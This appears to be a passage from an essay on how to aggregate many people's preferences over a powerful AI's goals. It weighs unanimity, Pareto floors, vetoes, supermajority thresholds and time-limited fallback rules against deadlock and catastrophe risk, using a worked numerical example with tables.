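*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) deals with copies by using instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and isn't affected by near-copies. A jury of models, each trained to predict one person's preferences, votes on the AI's possible answers. In Freedman's tests with simulated people, the choice of voting rule could substantially change the result. In the example, instant-runoff voting would choose M straight away, because 51 people put it first.

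### A floor under everyone, or a way out of danger

The strict Pareto rule is the only one in the comparison that always rules out M, however many people would gain from it. Its protection is incomplete, since people who hate each other can agree to mutual harm, and created minds may not count. It also protects people only from falling below the baseline, so it doesn't help someone who is being tortured today.

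The floor also doesn't protect anyone from dangers already in the baseline. Suppose the world has a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If C would end that danger but the extremist blocks it because he would lose one point, everyone, including him, is left with about a 63 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe within the century. He might withdraw his objection once he understood this, but Cederborg's most stubborn characters would not.

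How bad this is depends partly on which disasters a person most wants to avoid. Suppose a century of deadlock could not lead to extreme suffering that lasts forever, while a looser rule would end the yearly danger but carry a small chance of such suffering.

| | Good future | Extinction | Lasting extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock under the strict rule | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Agreement under a looser rule | 90% | 9% | 1% |

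If a good future scores 1 and extinction scores 0, someone who mainly fears extinction might score lasting suffering as −1. The looser rule is then worth 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 to her, compared with 0.37 for deadlock. Someone who mainly fears extreme suffering might score it as −1,000, which makes the looser rule worth 0.90 − 10 = −9.1, so he would prefer deadlock. The two rules would be worth the same to someone who scored the suffering as about −53.

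These verdicts are sensitive to the invented numbers, especially the zero chance of lasting suffering under deadlock. A deadlocked world could also end in a lasting dictatorship, or with an AI that keeps people alive in misery. If more than about one in 63 catastrophes took such a form, deadlock would bring more than a 1 per cent chance of lasting suffering. The man who feared suffering most should then prefer the looser rule too. The strict rule restrains only those who follow it, so others could still create the outcome he dreads.

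The person who fears extinction might also change her mind about the strict rule. If people stop racing because they know the rule protects them, the yearly danger could fall. If it fell to 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century would be about 90 per cent even without an agreement, and she would find the strict rule at least as good as the looser one. This requires that people trust the rule even though it has produced no agreement, and that the danger comes mainly from the race.

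A rule that requires everyone's agreement could produce a hasty decision instead of a long deadlock. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* describes several governments that jointly control an AI able to stop all rival projects. In principle, this gives them unlimited time to decide what to do next. But if they can use the AI only by consensus, they may fear losing that consensus after an election in one of the countries. They might then rush to launch a far more powerful AI with the best goal anyone has come up with so far, even if they know this is risky. Some leaders might also want to settle everything before their terms end.

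### Ending a deadlock

The simplest fallback is to require nearly everyone's agreement. Any threshold above 52 and up to 99 per cent would allow C and stop M and S, even if the extremist's indifference to M counted as approval. But a 99 per cent threshold would also allow a plan that gave 99 people one point each and took 1,000 from the last person. Dong and colleagues note that counting approvals can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a close-knit minority that would suffer badly, so they combine a threshold with vetoes for groups. In the example, these vetoes wouldn't help a single victim.

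A limit on each person's loss would protect that victim. If nobody could end up below −5, C would pass and the plan that took 1,000 points from one person would fail. But the extremist could claim that he would lose six points under C. Defining the limit by things that other people can check, such as death, imprisonment or torture, would be safer, but then each person would no longer be the judge of his own losses.

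In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) favour majority rule with a separate veto. People can vote for a plan, vote against it, or veto it. Someone who merely doubts that the plan will work can vote against it without blocking everyone else. This could prevent some accidental deadlocks, but the extremist would still use his veto.

The strict rule could also apply for a fixed period, after which a default rule takes over. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the chance that it happens before the switch is 4.9 per cent with a five-year limit, 9.6 per cent with a ten-year limit and 26 per cent with a thirty-year limit. A short limit looks safer, but it also makes waiting more attractive to anyone who would do well under the default.

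Suppose the limit is five years and people score 0 if the catastrophe comes first. They can then compare C today with what they expect from waiting.

| Default after five years | Each of the 51 expects | Each of the 48 expects | The extremist expects | Who gains by refusing C today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 10.5 | −95.1 | 0 | The 51 and the extremist |
| Random dictator | 9.8 | −44.0 | 9.1 | The extremist |
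| Proportional veto core | 9.5 | 9.5 | −0.95 | The extremist, slightly |

If majority rule is the default, the 51 will turn down C and wait for M. The minority would give up a lot to avoid that. If points can be transferred, its members could give away all ten points they gain from C, raising each of the 51 to about 19. The Pareto test would allow this deal because the minority would be no worse off than today. So the strict rule would keep the minority at 0, while the majority could use the threat of M to take everything above that. With a limit of ten years, the majority would be slightly better off accepting C at once, because the risk of losing everything would outweigh the extra point.

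If a random dictator is the default, both large groups want C today, but the extremist would need about ten points in compensation to agree. The others could provide this by giving up a tenth of a point each. Under the veto core, no one has a reason to hold out for a large gain. The extremist can still delay C for five years to put off losing a point, but two points would be more than enough to satisfy him if he accepted compensation. The veto core therefore works better here as a default than the other two, provided that the majority can't add copies of M to the list and the minority isn't too small.

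A narrower default would override vetoes only to reduce the danger of catastrophe and leave the division of the gains to the strict rule. The extremist could then stop the others from dividing up the galaxies but not from shutting down a dangerous project. Polish nobles similarly got around their own veto by forming confederations. But many plans both reduce the danger and divide the gains, since whoever controls the system that prevents a catastrophe may also control everything else. Like a baseline that rests on a forecast, this default would also reward people for exaggerating the danger.

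Every fallback also requires the people it overrides to comply. In *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, Macé and Treibich (2021) find that when nobody can enforce decisions, keeping every group cooperating may require giving some of them a veto. The 99 might have to give one to an extremist who leads a country with its own AI project.
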